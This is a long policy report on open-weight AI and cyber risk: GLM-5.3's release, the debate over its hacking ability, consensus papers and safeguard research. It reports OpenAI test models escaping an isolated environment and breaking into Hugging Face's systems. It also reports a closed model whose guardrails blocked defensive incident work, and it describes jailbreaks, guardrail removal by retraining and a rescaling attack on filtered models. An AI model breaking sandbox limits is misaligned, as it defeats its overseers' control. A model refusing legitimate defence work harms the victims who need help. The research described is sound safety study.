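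In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

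The draft makes finer distinctions than most of what people argued about in Washington. It treats hosted access differently from handing over a model, and old releases differently from new ones. However, open-source exports would still need a licence, though a simpler one, so the state could refuse to let a company publish, which is the power that American advocates of open release most fear. Chinese companies may also disagree with the policy despite the relative calm, because they cannot easily campaign against their government as Nvidia and its co-signatories did, and officials settle much of the argument in private meetings like the one in July.

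The draft makes Chinese models less dependable for other countries. The October CNAS note *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. The exemption for published technology covers models these countries have already downloaded, but does not protect their access to better ones. Malaysian officials have described Chinese open models as "something you can control", but without newer releases Malaysia would keep control only of a model that was becoming outdated.

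American supply has been uncertain too. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule limiting developing countries' access to advanced chips, then withdrew it by May. Some developers in Southeast Asia have responded by building their regional models on both American and Chinese models. This protects them against losing either supplier, as long as they keep the skills and software to work with both.

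## GLM-5.3: one model, two readings

On 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. It considered the model too good at hacking to publish straight away, so it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety tests. It released them later that month. In September Anthropic warned that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, and in October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that little seemed to have changed. The two sides accept most of the same measurements but disagree about what follows from them.

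### Two weeks of tests

GLM-5.3 is a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws in software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this second improvement as larger than Z.ai had intended.

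In 2025 OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, with little effect. Z.ai's training had a large effect on a stronger model, so release-day tests of a published model may now understate what it could do after further training. Few criminals are likely to have the resources for training on this scale, but some governments do.

Moonshot had also waited 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, so the gap was not unusual, but Z.ai used it for security checks. Selected partners could try GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, and at first only they and verified users could use its most sensitive hacking functions, according to KrASIA. OpenAI and Anthropic also vet the organisations that use their best hacking models, but they have no plans to publish the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights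 were published.

Stronger safeguards would not constrain anyone who retrained the model, so any lasting benefit from the delay had to come from the partners finding and fixing flaws in the meantime. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before finishing the tests, so it is doubtful that a bad result would have stopped the release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the release "lent both sides credibility". Advocates of restriction could point out that even a company committed to open weights now thought a model too risky to publish immediately. Advocates of open release could answer that the company had taken precautions without a law forcing it to.

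On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. Brockman did not say how much worse attacks would become, or by when. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* called the warning a "specific, dated prediction", though the only date Brockman gave was for the model's release.

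### How good the models are at hacking

The best-documented measurement is of the previous model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached its July estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

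| Test | What the models had to do | Closed model that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Solve 70 problems at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Simulated company network | Carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

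In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

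AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 was the first real test of that. Z.ai published these scores, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports them:

| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
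| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting them. The second column shows the ExploitBench score, which, according to Z.ai's notes on *GLM-5.3*, averages the capabilities a model achieves on 41 tasks, so partial attacks also count. When American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on the same 41 tasks in July, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. A model can therefore earn about a third of the marks without completing the most serious kind of attack.

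*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats Kimi K3's failure as a sign that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat. The failure was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same benchmark. Outside testers soon confirmed the improvement, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

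Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. It had announced Mythos Preview in April but gave only trusted defenders access, because the model was the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

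If both models had 410 attempts, they succeeded 12.2% and 13.7% of the time. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3, so it is not good evidence that either model was better. By this measure, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April was free to download less than five months later. But both models failed more than five times out of six. Anthropic was also comparing GLM-5.3 with its April model, and the newer Mythos 5 is well ahead of GLM-5.3 in the scores Z.ai itself published.

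Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about open models. A programmer who writes as jyn acknowledged this in *a year to fix security* but thought the company was right in this case. Other testers also support the main finding. On 17 September, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once but had never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

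The research group Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index and placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, so GLM-5.3 isn't evidence that the gap is still shrinking, though it does show that open models reach each new level within months, including the level that caused alarm in April.

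These government tests came too late to inform Z.ai's decision to release the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was finished 22 days after the release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 also appeared after that model was released. Mythos Preview had given governments the kind of early warning NTIA hoped to get from closed models, but it left them less than five months to act.

### What safeguards could have changed

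Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI had found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers. Better safeguards would have helped while Z.ai hosted the model, and they might still deter people with little skill. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called removing an open model's guardrails "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The complaint about weak safeguards is therefore mostly about publishing the weights at all.

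Z.ai had more control over what it taught the model. Advocates of restriction could fairly ask why a company that planned to publish the weights had trained the model so intensively to find security flaws. Z.ai answered that defenders need this skill too.

### The defenders' case

The best evidence for that answer comes from a real emergency. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safeguards off, in an environment it believed was well isolated. According to OpenAI, the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

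After a closed AI model carried out the intrusion, Hugging Face tried to use another closed model, an American one it did not name, to help deal with it. That model's guardrails against hacking made it useless for the purpose, according to Fortune (2026), so the company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Investigating an attack involves showing a model the attacker's commands and code, and a filter may not be able to tell someone who is studying them from someone who plans to use them.

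A developer of closed models can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance. Brockman urged security teams to apply for OpenAI's trusted access programme and practise with its tools before they need them. That is sensible advice for a large company, but a small one may never apply, and a victim cannot wait during an attack for approval that an open model would not require.

The Hugging Face case shows that GLM-5.2 was useful for investigating an attack, but not that defenders needed a successor twice as good at carrying one out. They may need it to find out which flaws attackers can really exploit, so that they can fix those first. But they could get the same help from a closed model if its developer trusted them.

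Both kinds of access have led to large-scale repairs. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The two figures may not count the same things, but Anthropic's shows that defenders can achieve a great deal without the weights. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

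The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a broader argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, and that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because the developers watch for abuse. Saxe therefore wants closed developers to give defenders wide, monitored access to their models' hacking abilities, and American companies to publish more open models.

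Yet Saxe also wrote a post called *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that private AI agents could transform organised cybercrime by helping with many stages of an attack at once. The two positions are consistent, because if attackers already have a dangerous open model, keeping good tools from defenders makes matters worse. Someone can therefore regard open models as a serious danger and still oppose restrictions, a view people overlook when they sort the debate into two camps.

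Some governments had reached a similar conclusion by June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren understood the agencies to believe that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people any longer, so organisations had to strengthen their systems. This is persuasive for models that people have already downloaded, but less so for the next one, because each month before its release gives defenders time to fix flaws. AISI calls this "preparation time" and treats it as one of the main reasons to measure the gap.

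### Lambert's reply

Lambert's post "The cyber risk discourse is broken" appeared on 6 October, a week after Anthropic's report and just over a month after the weights were released. Lambert agreed that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had made Mythos Preview so alarming, but saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert argued that even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have increased without a sudden leap in danger, and the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, the people warning about open weights were in effect predicting that current open models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and they were likely to be wrong.

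Critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) reviewed what people had said in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had indeed said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile governments. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert argued that how people hear a warning matters, whatever its exact wording.

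That is a fair point about politics, since officials may well act on the impression they get. But it is a poor way to test a prediction, because a quiet autumn could prove Wiblin wrong and still be compatible with what Anthropic wrote. Lambert did quote the original words, so readers could judge for themselves, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being "nervous about it".

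### How soon harm would appear

A month is long enough for some kinds of harm to appear. When a software company publishes a security fix, it can take days or weeks to reach users, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), with colleagues at Epoch AI, showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could turn a fix into a working attack without human help. It succeeded against six recent releases of the Firefox browser, and the computing for an attack cost about $1,000. Someone could have begun such attacks within days of the model's release.

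Lambert replied that an exploit is only one step, because an attacker still has to get people to visit a harmful website. Other attacks take longer to prepare. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which need about 380 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A criminal group would have to rent or buy suitable servers, adapt the model and choose its targets. Spies would try to stay hidden for as long as possible. The lack of visible harm by 6 October is therefore some evidence against a sudden wave of simple attacks, but hardly any against slower ones.

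### Who would notice

Tracing an attack to an open model is harder still. The developer of a closed model has records of what its users asked for, and Anthropic has used such records to publish accounts of criminals and spies who misused Claude. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, only they have the records. Investigators may find the attackers' tools and still not know which model wrote them. Publicly known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if attackers mostly use open ones.

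To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that GLM-5.3 had played an important part in ten serious attacks by early October, and that each had a 5% chance of being noticed, traced to the model and made public by then. The chance that no case had become public would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the chance for each attack were 30%, the chance of no public case would be only about 3%. Lambert's evidence is therefore strong against attacks that everyone would see, such as a long power cut, but weak against quiet theft.

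Investigators do sometimes identify the tools attackers use. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But the attack took place before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and open-source agents can also run on closed models, since an agent is only the software that directs a model's work.

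The same difficulty affects evidence for the other side. So many serious software flaws were revealed in October that people began to call it "Black October". The worst was in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, and it let an attacker take over a site's server. But according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the people who found it were using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and planned to have a fix ready before anyone announced the flaw. So at least part of the surge came from defenders doing what Brockman had urged.

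Some of the harm was certainly real. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents from the weeks before 30 November, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and break-ins at several software companies. It doesn't attribute any of them to an AI model, and it attributes one, a halt to American flights, to a router upgrade. Lambert warned that thefts from cryptocurrency companies are a poor indicator because large ones happened long before these models existed. The autumn's incidents therefore don't confirm Brockman's warning, and the quiet September before them didn't refute it.

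### What would change their minds

Lambert comes closest to saying what would prove the view wrong, by distinguishing between technology companies having to "work extra hard to keep us secure" and "public infrastructure" going down. Repeated failures of hospitals or power networks after AI-assisted attacks would therefore count against Lambert's view. But Lambert sets no date and doesn't say how anyone would establish that an open model was responsible.

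Brockman does not say what observation would show that the warning about GLM-5.3 was mistaken. Anthropic's main claim is about what malicious hackers can now do, so a year without a major attack would not disprove it. Defenders might just have repaired their systems in time, which is what Anthropic hoped to achieve by giving them Mythos Preview first.

The experts Axios consulted in July expected easily altered open models to be able to repeat the Hugging Face break-in within months. That claim is easier to check, because researchers can test it in a laboratory without waiting for a crime. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which suggests that it had some of the necessary capability by October.

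Security companies could test for harm by measuring the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on people who have not installed it. If models like GLM-5.3 make it much easier to turn published patches into attacks, that interval should have fallen since August 2026. Companies could compare it before and after GLM-5.3's release without knowing which model an attacker used. They would still have to separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which can speed up the same work, but both camps could agree on the measure before they knew the result.

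## Attempts to write down shared ground

Several groups tried to write down what the two camps agreed on. The fullest attempt began in late April 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought people with different views of open models to a conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. After several days of discussion, they signed a joint paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which Carnegie published on 23 July. They concluded that it was no longer accurate to describe the release of weights as an ideological fight between rigid camps, and listed many questions they could not answer.

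### Who met at Bellagio

The eighteen signatories included employees of Meta, which published model weights, and of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which mostly did not. Aviya Skowron came from EleutherAI and Irene Solaiman from Hugging Face, two organisations that depend on open models. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper that a critic had described as a call for a ban, signed alongside Deborah Raji, who had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness, and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security.

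The range of signatories gives the agreement some weight, but they spoke only for themselves and wrote that their points did not commit their employers. They described the discussions as intensive and structured but recorded no dissents, so readers cannot tell which points were hard to agree on.

Nobody from OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral or any Chinese developer signed. The group also lacked investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, protest organisers, and the sponsors of SB 1047, the bill the camps were fighting over that summer. The Bellagio group therefore included people from both camps, but few of those campaigning hardest.

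### The seven points

The table lists the points that Bateman and colleagues thought both camps could accept, and what each would resolve for a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

| Point of agreement | What it settles in a particular case |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models both have a lasting role, but a small subset, mainly future models, may need a more restrictive release | Nothing, until someone says which models belong to the subset |
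| Openness takes many forms and serves many aims, and publishing weights is not always necessary or sufficient | Nothing directly |
| Publishing weights tends to magnify both the good and the harm a model can do | That the decision deserves extra care |
| Developers should weigh marginal risks and benefits, and test more capable models more thoroughly | That nobody should publish a leading model without serious tests |
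| No compelling evidence showed that a major company had published a model it clearly should have kept back | That there was little case for restricting the models of the day |
| Release decisions involve value judgements, which developers must reason through, apply consistently and explain | That an unexplained decision is unacceptable, whichever way it goes |
| Open models are not the same as open-source software | What to call the model |

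The demands for tests and for public reasons come closest to settling whether a particular model should be released, because a developer can clearly fail to meet them. But a developer could meet both fully and still either publish or withhold the model.

The signatories' most practical proposal was "precautionary friction", by which they meant staged release, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, and structured access, in which chosen outsiders can use a model for a stated purpose without the developer publishing its weights. They thought the most advanced models should in many cases go through a step like these before anyone published the weights.

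### What they left open

Bateman and colleagues followed the seven points with 17 questions. They asked how much publishing weights matters, given that closed developers disclose little about how well they monitor misuse, and whether better tests would settle policy disputes. They wrote that some people in the wider debate hoped tests would show how close a model was to a danger zone, while others expected people to keep arguing about where that zone began. The signatories also worried that companies with an interest in delay would exploit the limits of testing, as had happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

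Two questions dealt with risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer should act. Several companies had published thresholds by then, but in terms too abstract for outsiders to predict how the companies would apply them. Numerical thresholds, such as a limit on training compute, are easy to enforce but can be misleading, while thresholds described in words adapt better to new evidence but leave the company plenty of room to interpret them.

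Other questions were about who should decide. The signatories suggested that independent foundations might set a standard for release, or that insurers might act as a "soft regulator", an idea that resembles the insurance scheme Gopal and colleagues proposed in 2023. They also recommended drafting model federal laws in case a disaster or a court ruling suddenly made Congress willing to act.

### Was the conflict receding?

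The signatories thought so mainly because large companies had begun to publish some models and keep others closed, researchers were writing about the options between open and closed, and many replies to the US government's 2024 consultation on open weights were nuanced. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose director of strategy signed the Carnegie paper, had likewise called the clash between two camps "an oversimplification".

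This is good evidence about experts who attend workshops and answer consultations, but weaker evidence about politics. In the month Carnegie published the paper, SB 1047's author complained of how toxic the division over the bill had become. Signatories of a joint paper could agree that some models might need restrictions without anyone losing money or control, but legislators drafting a bill had to specify who would be liable for a modified copy.

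They did foresee one danger, writing that experts still dominated the debate and that a wider public would bring new information but also "polarization, populism, and gridlock".

### Columbia and Demos

Mozilla and Columbia University held two meetings in 2024, known as the Columbia Convenings, one on what openness in AI means and the other on openness and safety. The same year, the British think tank Demos, which Seger had joined, published *Open horizons*, on what evidence people should collect before releasing a model. In its summary, Demos agrees with Carnegie that an "us-v.-them standoff" had "evolved productively into collaborative conversations".

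*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares how earlier surveys treated five kinds of safeguard that suit open-weight models.

| Kind of safeguard | Proceedings of the Columbia safety meeting | Seger's 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Covered | Covered |
| Training a model to resist tampering | Covered | Covered |
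| Testing what a tampered model can do | Not covered | Covered |
| Releasing a model in stages | Not covered | Covered |
| Tracing models after release | Not covered | Covered |

The Columbia proceedings, from a meeting led by an advocate of open release, covered ways to make a model safer but not ways to hold back its release. Seger covered both, along with identity checks on users and the withdrawal of dangerous models. One comparison is weak evidence of what a meeting discussed, but it suggests people could agree more easily on improving a model than on delaying its release.

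The same people also appear repeatedly on these papers. Seger is one of the 22 people who wrote the 2026 survey of open problems. So are Rishi Bommasani, who had helped to judge part of Seger's 2023 paper incomplete, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated fund sponsored SB 1047. Researchers from both camps evidently work together well. But because they already work together, their agreement is weaker evidence of a wider consensus than the number of papers suggests.

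### One model through the tiers

Özcan and colleagues went further than Carnegie by linking the degree of openness to the evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* is dated July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. Its scheme has no numbered levels.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can help biologists work out why an experiment with a virus failed. The company would first test what the model could do in particular threat scenarios, using standards that government safety institutes had helped write. If the danger was low, as it is for most models, the company would publish the weights.

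If the model crosses the threshold for biology but could also speed up vaccine research, the company would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved applicants. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment on machines the company controls, without receiving the weights. If even this looked unsafe, the company would release nothing. Better safeguards might later justify moving the model to a more open tier.

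Downloads for vetted researchers are the weakest part of the scheme. Meta tried this with LLaMA in 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within days. If each approved researcher has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 researchers (1 − 0.99^20) and about 87% with 200. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it costs money to run and allows less research on the model's inner workings.

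The scheme also depends on developers using the same thresholds. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic took special precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure that danger, so R1 may have been safer. But the company in the example would gain little by withholding its model if a rival published an equally dangerous one.

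### Staged release

Staged release requires less new technology than the other technical compromises. Thinking Machines, the American start-up behind Inkling, promised in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A few defenders might first use a model through the company's service to find flaws in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's machines, and safety researchers could examine its inner workings. After that, the public would use a monitored version, and only then might the company publish the weights. The company could stop at any step.

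Four outside organisations examined Inkling, and Thinking Machines retrained copies of it to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, so the release was not a hard test of this policy. Thinking Machines concedes that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a more dangerous model to the next stage, or what should stop it.

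Timing is also difficult, because each stage has to last long enough for defenders to use what they learn, but other developers' open models catch up within months. Z.ai allowed about two weeks for tests of GLM-5.3.

Casper and colleagues looked for intermediate options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its servers. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and a text model would have to contact the servers for every word fragment it produced. A developer could also publish a model in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs, but existing methods for doing this can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

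### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If filtering worked well, it would make compromise much easier, because developers could publish models that lack dangerous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

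The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats but no worse in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards.

That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. A serious attacker could spend thousands of times as much. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about harmless but related facts. Someone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess.

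Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by attaching a scientific paper. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, helped prevent this. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues answer that someone who can already find the right document gains less from the model. This is less true when a novice needs the model to explain the document.

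Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Knowledge about viruses comes largely from particular texts, whereas hacking skills overlap with those used in ordinary programming and defence. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering would therefore do more to address Dario Amodei's fears of biological attack than the hacking risks of GLM-5.3. Results vary even in biology, since OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

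*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. A language model relates words to one another by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by 8 and dividing all the keys by 8 leaves every product unchanged, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. But if the model is then trained further with the simplest training method, the weights behind the queries in effect change 64 times more slowly than they would have, and those behind the keys 64 times faster.

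Rosati and colleagues applied this trick to the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and then retrained it for 293 steps on biology questions.

| Model | Score on the questions used for retraining | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They concluded that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once researchers take such tricks into account, but their numbers support a more modest conclusion. Rescaling closed the whole gap on the questions used for retraining, which a model can partly memorise, but only about 60% of the gap on the other questions. The remaining six points could be chance, since each figure averages only three runs. The table also compares the rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model that was not rescaled, although an attacker could look for a scaling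 that speeds up the unfiltered model's retraining too. Still, an attacker can remove much of filtering's measured advantage with one simple change that needs no extra data.

Other researchers remain more optimistic about data filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), from the same month, still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In its experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models made them worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. The loss was generally greater in larger models.

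### Models that resist tampering

Other researchers try to make safeguards hard to remove from the finished model, without changing its training data. Inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues found that even the best last only a few hundred steps when other people test them.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary, MIT Technology Review mentioned a preprint in October 2026 which found that no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found the same for models trained to refuse harmful requests. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, to exclude attacks that had simply broken the model.

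All 21 models, including five with special defences, failed against at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their results do not refute *Deep Ignorance*. But *Deep Ignorance* reports a successful attack on its own models, so neither filtering nor these defences yet give developers a safeguard they can rely on after publishing a model.

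A breakable safeguard can still be useful, because it may stop people with little skill or money. But Tse and colleagues point out that these people can download a copy that a skilled team has already altered. A developer therefore has to ask how much work the safeguard would create for the most capable person willing to share the altered copy.

### What became of the 2024 consensus

The Bellagio group's agreement that open and closed models would coexist has held up well. OpenAI published gpt-oss and kept its best models closed. In July 2026 the companies that signed the letter defending open weights rejected a general ban, as did Amodei, who answered the letter. But each side's motives were again a main subject of the argument, so the group was more accurate about positions than about how people would treat one another.

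Marginal risk also spread as a standard. The US government's report on open weights used it a week after the Carnegie paper, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines later used it to justify releases. The Carnegie paper deserves little credit for this, because Kapoor and colleagues had set out the idea five months earlier.

Companies have been slower to run the tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes. Thinking Machines has since run a similar test, but such tests are still far from routine, even though both camps endorse them.

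The claim that no major company had clearly made a mistake was doubtful even in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that open image models added considerably to the number of fake sexual images of real people, and Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The signatories knew of this but treated it mainly as a problem with small models, some of them built to do harm. They might also answer that the benefits of the original models outweighed the harm. The claim remained plausible for longer for text models. GLM-5.3 is the most serious challenge to it, but researchers disagree about whether its release has caused much damage.

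More capable models are the main reason events have overtaken the paper's caution about the future. In July 2024, dangerous hacking ability was mainly a concern for the "select subset" of models that might come later, but two years later people could download models that had it.

The new models also came from companies that had not been at Bellagio. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists ten key open-weight models released between January 2025 and August 2026, nine of them from Chinese companies. American and European experts had agreed on how developers should behave just before most of the important releases began to come from elsewhere. Tse and colleagues partly made up for this in November 2026 with a framework that a Chinese developer helped to write. It recommends staged release for models of intermediate risk.

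No major law has adopted the Carnegie paper's central proposal, that developers release dangerous models in stages. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires this. SB 53 comes closest to another of the paper's seven points, because it makes large developers explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks. Legislators could easily have arrived at that requirement without the Carnegie paper.

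### Agreement without a threshold

One objection to consensus papers is that people can sign them only because they leave out the hardest question, which is how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be allowed by default and restricted only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. People on both sides could accept all seven Carnegie points and still disagree about whether to publish a model whose risk nobody can estimate well.

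The signatories acknowledged this gap in 2024, writing that the real debate was about "how to draw practical lines in specific cases". Leaving that question open was reasonable, because tests were poor and a number chosen that summer would probably have become outdated. People also need to agree on what to measure before they can argue usefully about how much is too much.

That answer has become less convincing, because more than two years later Tse and colleagues still write that nobody has set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They offer a rule for how much testing a release needs, but not for which findings should stop it. Under their rule, a model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks.

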